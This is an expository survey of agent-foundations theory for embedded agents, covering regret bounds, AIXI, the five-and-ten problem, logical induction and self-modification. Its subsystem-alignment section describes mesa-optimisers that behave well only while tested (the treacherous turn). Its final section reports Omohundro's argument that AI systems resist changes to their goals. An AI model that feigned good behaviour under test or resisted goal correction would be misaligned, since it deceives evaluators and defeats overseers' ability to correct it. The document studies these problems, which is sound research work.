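# Regret bounds, equilibrium concepts and safety constraints for agents that are part of their own environment

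## What changes when the agent is inside its environment

An embedded agent is a physical or computational part of the environment it acts on. People, robots and computer programs are all embedded agents. Other parts of the environment can damage, copy, predict or rewrite them, and some can rewrite themselves. The standard mathematics of rational choice instead describes dualistic agents, which are separate from their environment and interact with it only through fixed input and output channels. For dualistic agents, theorists have proved bounds on how much reward a learner loses while it learns, and have established conditions under which several learners reach an equilibrium or an agent satisfies a safety constraint. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, are investigating how far these results hold for embedded agents.

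### The loop of action, observation and reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes its most general form. At step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. For a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets, the observations come from cameras and sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward.

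The agent tries to maximise value, the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Here $h$ is the history before step $t$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight on the reward at step $k$. Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, about 99 per cent of the weight falls on the next 44 steps.

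Regret is the reward a stated benchmark would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Leike's benchmark is the best policy for the true environment, followed from the start by someone who knew what that environment was, and the sum carries no discount:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big].$$

Take two levers, one that always pays 0 and one that always pays 1. Over 1,000 pulls the benchmark earns 1,000. A policy that picks a lever by coin toss earns about 500, so its regret is about 500 and keeps growing in proportion to time. Now take a policy that pulls the good lever except on pulls 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It errs ten times in the first thousand pulls and twenty times in the first million. Its regret is sublinear, meaning that the loss per step shrinks towards zero, and theorists usually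 count a class of problems as learnable when some algorithm guarantees this. (No algorithm can if the class includes traps, actions after which the agent can never recover some reward.)

The same policy does badly if judged by whether its value converges to the optimum. Leike points out that its discounted value falls short of the optimum by at least $1-\gamma$ at every time step that is a power of two. Low regret and convergence to the optimal value are separate properties, so a regret claim means little without its benchmark.

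When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy has a higher value for that agent while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. In the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

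A learner does not know $\mu$. A Bayesian learner starts with a class of candidate environments, gives each a positive prior weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the candidates. It buys a good deal. Leike proves that under realizability a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the true value. (The result is silent about actions the agent never tries.)

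*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that even without realizability, a Bayesian's predictions are never much worse in total than those of any one candidate hypothesis. If the loss on each observation is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it, the extra loss against a candidate with prior weight 1/1,024 is at most 10 bits. However, the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, but the coin is fair. Each toss multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by 3 or by 1/3, so the odds wander at random, and the agent becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, without end.

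### AIXI, and why it cannot find itself in the world

The best-known dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture. With a last step $m$, its action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

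The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, and $q$ is a program for it that represents one way the world might work. The sum includes only programs that reproduce the percepts when given the actions. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. The alternating maxima and sums describe ordinary planning, in which the agent chooses the best action, averages over the percepts it might receive, and chooses again.

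No program can carry this out exactly. Leike gives a short proof by contradiction for the mixture that predicts sequences of bits. Suppose a program could compute the mixture's predictions. Then another program could compute which bit the mixture considers less likely at each step, and print that bit. The mixture gives each such bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But this second program is itself one of the candidates in the mixture, with some fixed weight, say $2^{-100}$, so the mixture must always give its output at least that probability. This is impossible by bit 101, when the probability can be at most $2^{-101}$. A predictor that learns every program's output therefore has to be more powerful than every program. AIXI's choice of action is even harder to compute. Leike shows that it is not even limit-computable, meaning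 that no program can produce approximations that converge to it, even without indicating how close they are. A version that only requires nearly optimal actions is limit-computable.

If the world contains AIXI itself, or a second AIXI, the percepts depend on behaviour that no program can compute. In general, no candidate program then generates those percepts, so realizability fails, and more computing power would not help.

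An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as one stream. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Since the actions come from outside the hypothesis class, they let an adversary choose them. In their test environment, each percept copies the action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct copies goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive constant. The result is limited because Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also show that the predictor does learn every deterministic computable environment if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

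### A player outside the game and an agent inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is the kind of agent that AIXI describes well. He is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can keep a complete model of the game in his head, along with models of every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

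"Embedded Agency" describes an agent, Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed actions into, because the environment already contains her and the action she will take is a fact about that environment. This leads to four complications.

Emmy, the embedded agent, has no well-defined input and output channels. A copy of her in the next room, or someone with a good model of her, reacts to how she reasons as well as to what she does, and that influence doesn't pass through an output channel.

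An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an exact model of that environment, let alone of all the alternatives. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this point by modeling the agent as an automaton simulated inside its environment, with a capacity bounded by its finite number of internal states. Even if an agent knew the exact laws and starting conditions of its universe, it might be too small to work out most of what follows from them.

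An embedded agent can reason about itself and change itself, so it can improve but can also damage its own goals. It is made of the same kind of parts as its environment, so anything that can go wrong with a machine in that environment can also go wrong with the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four features as separate. Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, can modify herself because she has parts, and she lacks clean input and output channels because a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her. They still use the list to divide the subject into four problem areas.

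Decision theory concerns how to define the best action when the outcome is no longer a function of the action. An agent that can prove what it will do has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else, and in the five-and-ten problem it can end up taking the smaller of two banknotes. Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can learn when its hypotheses do not include the truth. It also covers logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply, and the question of what happens to a goal when a better model of the world no longer contains the terms that define it. Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more capable successor, or becomes one. The original agent decides exactly what the successor will be, but has to trust it without being able to predict it, because the successor is more intelligent. Subsystem alignment concerns conflict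 among the agent's parts.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of one chapter, disputed that a theory of Alexei is a useful starting point for a theory of Emmy. The commenter argued that theories like AIXI get their content from being defined one level above the agents they evaluate. The ideal rule is to search all the strategies a real machine could run and follow the best one, but that rule is usually not itself a strategy the machine could run. Any averaging or preference for simplicity that a real computer can manage already happens inside one practical strategy, so the ideal describes only the extra gain from doing these things uncomputably. Another reader answered that in chess, exhaustive search is out of reach, but a program can play decently by searching a few moves ahead and scoring the final positions with a rule of thumb. The first commenter replied that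 many different series converge on $\pi$ and some are useless when cut short, so the fact that a method approximates an optimum does not explain why it works.

The objection is strong against AIXI as a blueprint. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI mostly for contrast, and they agree that embedded agents face problems different in kind from the one it solves. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, proposes separating two kinds of difficulty. The first is limits on computation. A full theory of these would come close to a design for an optimal program on a given machine, which is a lot to ask of a theory. The second is influence that bypasses the official channels, such as an environment that corrupts the agent's code. Theorists can study this separately because it could trouble even an agent with unlimited computing power.

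### Conflict among an agent's own parts

Theorems about regret and equilibrium treat each agent as a single policy, so they cannot describe conflict between parts of the same agent. Any real agent has to build its reasoning out of smaller parts, though, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that some of those parts may come to pursue goals of their own.

Demski and Garrabrant start from a deliberately crude design with two subsystems. One tries to form accurate beliefs. The other uses those beliefs to measure how well it is doing and acts to raise the measure. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the believing one, the easiest way to raise the measure may be to fool the believing subsystem. The design works only while the two are evenly matched, so it lacks what they call robustness to relative scale. Generative adversarial networks have a similar problem. One network produces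 fakes and another tries to detect them, and training can break down when either gets too far ahead. Demski and Garrabrant also want designs that stay well behaved as the whole system becomes more powerful, and that fail safely when it is weaker than planned.

An agent's parts may have different goals, often because its task requires subgoals. An agent that builds houses may need a part that works on stairs, and that part should value stairs only as parts of houses. Giving it the entire goal of building houses would defeat the purpose, since the agent would then contain a second house-builder. The part therefore needs a simple pointer to the larger goal, but it may exploit that pointer, because it is hard to reward a subsystem for doing a task without also rewarding it for merely convincing the rest of the system that it has done so.

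Careful design might deal with this when designers write every part by hand, but search is harder to control. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, designers usually search a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well, and a rich enough space contains programs that are themselves optimisers. Demski and Garrabrant call the outer search the base optimiser and an optimiser that it finds a mesa-optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's objective has to be helpful on the cases the search checked, but it can differ from the base optimiser's objective. For example, a base optimiser that selects for making pizza may find a program whose objective is to knead dough. Their example from nature is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced creatures that want many other things.

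The gap matters most when circumstances change after training, because a capable mesa-optimiser may notice the change and exploit it. It may also recognise that it is being tested and perform well only to survive selection, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Developers could stage many false deployments during training to see whether the program misbehaves. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would help much. Machine learning ordinarily delivers good average performance, but a treacherous program can wait to fail until a single failure would do the most damage. The developers also cannot tell the system which moments matter, because the test depends on the system not knowing.

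They make this doubt more precise with a toy problem. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, a single 0 is a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Among programs of length $L$ that eventually print a 0, let $BB(L)$ be the longest wait before it appears. To be certain that an arbitrary program of that length is safe, an observer has to watch it print $BB(L)$ ones. $BB(L)$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Even if every other program of that length were easy to judge, the average wait would still outgrow every computable function, because the number of programs to divide $BB(L)$ by is only exponential in $L$.

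The argument is sound about certainty, but one extreme program can account for that entire average, and the argument gives no estimate for a typical program, let alone one that training would produce. It also depends on the ban on reading the code. It does rule out testing alone as a general justification for trusting opaque programs.

### What each kind of guarantee loses

An agent smaller than its environment cannot count on realizability, the assumption that its class of hypotheses contains the true environment. Some regret bounds depend on this assumption. For instance, Leike proves that Thompson sampling (draw one hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, act on it for a while, then draw again) has sublinear regret under a suitable discount, provided that the environment allows recovery from mistakes and belongs to the agent's countable class of hypotheses. The benchmark for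 regret is also awkward, because the best policy for the true environment may be too large for any machine of the agent's size to run.

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium requires that one agent's policy can vary while the others stay fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which calls dualistic agents "decoupled", illustrates the problem with two copies of one program playing the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Classical theory prescribes defection because it compares a player's options while holding the other's choice fixed. But identical copies will choose alike, so one will not switch without the other. To converge, agents that must learn about each other also need a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's prior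 gives some weight to the others' real policies.

A safety constraint such as "never take an action that risks more than this much harm" works only if the chosen action is the one that occurs and the process that checks the constraint keeps running as designed. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. An agent built like AIXI plans its actions without predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

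The old theorems are still true, but their premises no longer describe the agent, and newer work tries to prove results from weaker premises. The word "embedded" can mislead in that work, because most formal results remove only one part of the old boundary between agent and environment. A common approach models self-modification as a special action that specifies the policy to follow from the next step onwards. Whatever carries out that policy stays outside the model, so nothing in the model can damage it. Wyeth's treatment of the irradiated robot adds a function that may replace the chosen action with another, which represents a twitching arm but not damage to the robot's reasoning.

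Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in placing the agent inside its environment. In the most extreme model from their 2012 work, the agent is only a string of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even in this model, a designer outside the universe chooses which agent to put in it.

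## Choosing an action while able to predict one's own choice

An embedded agent can get stuck before it compares any of its options. If a deterministic program runs in a deterministic world, exactly one action will happen, and an agent that knows its own source code may be able to work out which. To ask what would happen if it did otherwise, the agent must then suppose something it can prove impossible. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such hypotheticals, or counterfactuals, contradict logic as well as the facts, and that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover that case.

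The usual calculation with probabilities breaks down too. To find the expected reward of an action $a$, the agent conditions on taking it. If the agent is certain that it will not take $a$, it gets

$$P(r\mid a)=\frac{P(r\text{ and }a)}{P(a)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

A standard Bayesian agent cannot avoid predicting its own choice, because probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what the agent's own code returns. A more limited reasoner might stay uncertain, but is not guaranteed to.

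### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent $A$ and the universe $U$ as two short programs, each able to refer to the other's code:

```
A:  search for a long time for a proof of
      "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)",  x and y from {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof with x > y turns up, take 5
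    otherwise, take 10

U:  if A = 10, pay 10
    if A = 5, pay 5
```

The program looks harmless, since taking the five seems to require a proof that five pays better. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ has a proof". The theorem states that if a proof system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$ itself:

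$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P .$$

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

Now let $P$ be the statement "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$". The agent's proof system can reason as follows.

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof.
2. The search will reach that proof or another one with $x>y$, so the agent takes 5.
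3. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent does not take 10. An if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true, so "if $A=10$ then $U=0$" is true as well.
5. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. This is $\Box P\to P$, and the system has just proved it from the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof.
7. The agent finds a proof with $x>y$ and takes 5.

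Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but the ten is worthless in it only because the agent will not take it. A longer search would not find a mistake, because there is none. The agent could also prove that taking the ten yields 10, and the two results would not conflict, since both are about an action it never takes. With a very short search, the agent would have found no proof and taken the ten. Experience does not help either, because the agent expects 5 and gets 5.

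The agent treats the bills differently because it takes the five if it finds a proof and otherwise takes the ten. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, shows that the same weakness affects any agent that has a default action and departs from it only if it proves another action is better. An agent that looks for an action provably worth at least 7 does not have this weakness, because it needs a proof only about the action it then takes. A sound system, one that proves only true statements, cannot be wrong about that action. The weakness comes from comparing the chosen action with the others.

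Demski and Garrabrant worry that an obvious formal account of choice fails on about the easiest decision there is, which people make without effort. They do not predict that future machines will fail this way, so their concern stands even if, as one could fairly object, nobody needs to build such an agent. People make absurd predictions too. Someone sure to take the $10 might say they would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction does no harm because it counts against the worse option.

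### Changing the order of the search

A fairer program would look for any proof of what each action yields, then take the action with the higher proven payoff. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. Trying short proofs first works here because the universe's code gives a short proof that taking either bill yields its face value.

It stops working when the universe is harder to predict. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), built an agent that is misled by a valid proof. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a family of proposals that includes these proof-searching agents. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays out the ten. A genuine proof has to trace that computation to the end. A spurious proof can skip it because the agent never takes that branch, so the spurious proof may be shorter.

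Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly which search orders are safe for an idealised agent that can always tell whether a statement has a proof. For each action, this agent goes through the possible payouts in a fixed order and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payout". Its choice depends only on each action's true payout and the payout it checks first for that action. Given a choice between 5 and 10, for example, the agent takes the 5 if the first payout it checks is 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10.

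The solution is to start the proof search for every action at a payout at least as high as any that could occur. Suppose the agent could prove that it would not take the ten. Then it could also prove "if I take the ten, I get a million", so it would record a million and choose an action based on a false prediction. A sound proof system rules that out, so the agent can never prove that it won't take the ten. Vladimir Nesov had proposed a rule with the same effect, known as "playing chicken with the universe", under which an agent that finds a proof that it will not take some action immediately takes that action. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for an agent given only the lists of actions and payouts, no other search order guarantees the best action.

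This solves the problem completely, but only for a narrow class of agents, and Benson-Tilsen has reservations about it. The agent succeeds by deliberately limiting what it knows about itself, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also adapts poorly to probabilities, because it may then only force the neglected action to have an infinitesimal probability.

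### Forcing the agent to explore

A real agent cannot be certain that its hardware will work, so it may never have to divide by zero when it conditions on an action it doesn't expect to take. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty makes the action's expected utility well defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may conclude that going right is terrible, because it is broken in every case it can imagine where it goes right.

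A more promising idea is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and learns from the result. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Exploration can still mislead an agent, because doing something unpredictably may have different consequences from doing it reliably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine applicants for a security guard job whose interviewer can read their source code. An applicant who steals only as a rare random experiment may get away with it, because the interviewer cannot foresee the theft or may excuse it as an anomaly. The interviewer does not hire an applicant who steals as a matter of policy.

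*Troll Bridge*, an online post setting out results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a harder case. An agent can cross a bridge for a reward of 10 or stay away for 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. For an agent that acts on proofs, a dumb reason means that its proof system is inconsistent. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and crosses anyway, it must also have proved that crossing yields something better. Its proof system is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10, and it stays away.

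That caution is defensible in an agent that acts only on proof, since no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, but it is much harder to defend in an agent that weighs probabilities. Eisenstat's argument also works against an agent that plays chicken by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero, if the troll punishes crossing for that reason. The agent becomes certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. Random exploration does not help if the troll also punishes crossing that results from exploration.

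A commenter found the reasoning sane: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, so I had better not cross. The post's author replied that a chess player who judged moves this way might avoid a good move only because making it would look insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. On this view, the player has to work out a move's consequences before deciding whether it is insane. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* develops an approach in which an agent's estimate of an action's consequences need not follow from what it can prove about that action. A proof that crossing is bad then no longer forces the agent to stay away. However, this approach permits very many counterfactual beliefs, so it needs a theory of which ones are irrational.

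### Logical induction

If proofs about its own actions can mislead an agent, it could try to learn the value of its actions instead. To do this, it needs beliefs that allow for uncertainty about logical facts, including facts about its own code. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to define a standard for such beliefs. Each sentence $\phi$ has a share that is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day $n$, $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$, is the reasoner's probability for $\phi$. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing set $D_n$ of proved sentences.

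A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. On day $n$, its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false consistent with $D_n$. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above, so that it risks a finite sum for unlimited gain. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader computable in polynomial time can exploit them. For example, if the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared and would gain 50 cents a day without end.

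Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market of this kind exists for any theorem prover. Its prices come to reflect patterns well before the proofs arrive. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of $\pi$, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The market can also price a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. This works because each trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is always a price at which it does neither.

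However, the criterion only constrains beliefs, and Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that an agent acting on such beliefs can still take the five forever, even without a spurious proof. This can happen if one trader begins with most of the market's money and places bets that are void unless the agent takes the ten, pushing the ten's expected payout below 5. The agent then takes the five, so the trader gets its money back and can place the same bets the next day. Other traders can't profit by correcting the price, because their bets are void too.

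Exploration fixes the problem in this example. If the agent tries each action with a small probability, it converges to taking the ten in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds. The agent has to actually explore, and it isn't enough for the market to expect each action with some small probability, because the bad trader loses money only when the agent takes the ten. Exploration can become rarer over time, but *density zero exploration*, a post on an idea of Garrabrant's, explains that the expected number of explorations must still be infinite. A chance of $2^{-n}$ on day $n$ adds up to only one expected exploration in total, which a rich enough trader can survive, while a chance of $1/n$ adds up to about 14 in the first million days and keeps growing. Even then, *a difficulty with density zero exploration* shows that the guarantee can fail when the agent has to wait a long time to learn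 whether it explored.

Garrabrant also objects that a single bad experiment could be disastrous, and that a random action may have different effects from a deliberate one. Troll Bridge depends on this difference. According to Eisenstat's results, an exploring agent of this type may cross safely for a long time, then discover the Löbian argument and never cross again.

### Bounded inductive rationality

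*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no counterfactual rewards: it assigns no reward to options the agent did not pick. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In round $t$ it picks one of finitely many options, states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1.

The motivating case has two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was about to choose and that the other was better, so no such agent can choose optimally. A deterministic agent also cannot achieve low regret when compared with the better option in each round, because it gets 1/2 less than that option whichever one it picks.

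In place of low regret, Oesterheld and colleagues set two requirements. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0 .$$

It must also deal fairly with every hypothesis in some chosen class, such as all those computable within a given time. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent rejects the hypothesis in any round where $h_t>e_t$. If it does so infinitely often, it needs evidence in the form of a set $M$ of rounds in which it followed the recommendation. In the rounds of rejection, the hypothesis's record on those tests,

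$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

must fall towards minus infinity.

Together these requirements solve a repeated five-and-ten problem. With the payouts scaled to 1/2 and 1, the hypothesis "take the ten and expect 1" is correct whenever the agent tests it, so its record never drops below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore 1 from some round onwards. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, its average reward must approach 1, so it must take the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A belief that the ten is worthless cannot persist untested, because the agent may not keep rejecting the ten without trying it. In the motivating case, the same argument leads the agent to the option that pays 1/2.

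The general theorem is that if some option always yields a reward of at least $L_t$ when chosen, and both the option and $L_t$ are efficient to compute, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. The same holds for the average reward of options that are random, or that look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. For example, an agent choosing between a fixed reward and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of $\pi$ learns to choose the digit when the fixed reward is below 1/2, provided it cannot predict the digits. Because the bound $L_t$ must hold whenever the option is chosen, the theorem may guarantee very little if the option rewards only those who choose it for the right reasons, as in the security guard's interview.

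The estimates are essential because an agent that simply followed whichever policy had earned more in the past could test a good policy only in rounds where every option was poor, and conclude that the policy was bad. Promises correct for this by letting the agent judge each policy against what was available at the time. Random testing would also remove the bias and make low regret achievable. But Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on a source of randomness, and they show that minimising regret can be perverse. In one of their examples, both options pay more when the agent is more likely to choose the first. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4, with a regret of 1/4 against the better option, while one that always takes the second earns 1/4 and has no regret.

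"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" constructs an agent that avoids overestimating its rewards in the long run and keeps testing hypotheses that promise more. The agent holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it promises or its savings, whichever is lower. The highest bidder decides the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so failed hypotheses can eventually bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits overestimation. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise the maximum reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

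All of these guarantees hold only in the limit, and logical induction has the same weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal" and its convergence bounds as uncomputable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the lack of any effective estimate of the computation required as a gap to fill.

In the auction, two agents can both count as rational under the theory yet differ greatly in how soon they test a hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis number $i$ an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first nine hypotheses all recommend the five and truthfully promise 1/2, and only the tenth recommends the ten. The tenth cannot win until it has saved more than 1/2, which takes about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$, which also meets the theory's conditions,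 it takes about 660. But if the tenth hypothesis promises 1 and delivers nothing, an agent using the larger allowance tests it about 40 times in the first million rounds, while an agent using the smaller one doesn't test it at all in that time.

It also does not limit the harm a single test may do beyond losing that round's reward. The agent aims only for the reward of the current decision, even though its choices may determine which decisions it faces later. An experiment that left it with only bad options in every later round would violate neither requirement.

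## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goals

An agent that aims only for the reward of its current decision cannot weigh an edit to its own code, because the edit affects every later decision. The edit might permanently speed up the agent's algorithms. It might also replace the agent's goal, and a capable agent would then pursue something else for the rest of its existence. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will try to keep its goals as they are. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that is present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

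### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a short version of the argument, which has five premises:

1. The system has a goal and takes the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. Some of its actions change its own software or hardware, and it can predict what those changes will do.
3. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, describes what the system wants.
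4. The system judges a change by the utility function it has now.
5. A future version with a different utility function would achieve less by the standard of the present one.

If these conditions hold, the system will avoid changing its utility function and will try to stop others from changing it. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books would destroy the books it now wants to protect if a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them.

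Designers might try to prevent the system from changing its own code. Omohundro expects this to fail if the system is capable enough and has something to gain, because it will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Even a system with a built-in revulsion to editing itself could build a second system to run the improved code.

The premise about utility functions relies on a theorem from economics that if an agent's choices do not maximise the expected value of some utility function, others can exploit it, so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles. Omohundro infers that a self-improving system will remove such inconsistencies where this doesn't take too many resources. He also infers that it will write its goals out explicitly,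 since a goal buried in the code could get lost in a later rewrite. This gives the system a reason to acquire a utility function but does not settle which one. A system with circular preferences has no utility function to preserve, and it has to give up some of those preferences to get one.

Omohundro admits three exceptions to the last premise. A utility function can refer to itself, for example by rewarding time when the stored function is zero. A utility function might take up so much storage that deleting an unused part is worthwhile. And an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and show it to an opponent to deter them, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman.

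*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) also considers agents under pressure to change their goals. A chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a system facing destruction would prefer a new utility function that kept some of its old goals, and a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. The last two cases are exceptions to the conclusion that an agent keeps its goals, but the reasoning still holds because the agent judges each change by its present utility function.

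The least defended premise is that an agent judges changes to itself by its present utility function. Omohundro's reason is that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise it and not some other utility. This holds for an agent that cares about whatever its utility function describes, but not for one built to get high scores from whichever function is doing the scoring. Some natural ways of formally defining a learning agent produce the second kind.

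### Treating an edit as an action

Hibbard (2012) formalized the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model, a policy maps each history to an action and the policy to use at the next step. He proved that the optimal agent always chooses its current policy as its successor. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would be worth more after some observation. Both policies get the same utility for the history so far, so the advantage would have to come from the next action and successor that the other policy picks. But the optimal agent already picks the best such pair, which is a contradiction.

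Hibbard assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that cannot read or write the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that the agent needs enough computing power to work out the values.

Taken literally, the theorem also implies that the agent cannot improve its predictions. Hibbard answers that an agent cannot use its present model of the world to judge whether a different model predicts better. It has to compare the models against what actually happened, and his agents are defined to do this at every step. Predicted consequences are the right basis only for judging a change to the utility function or discount rate.

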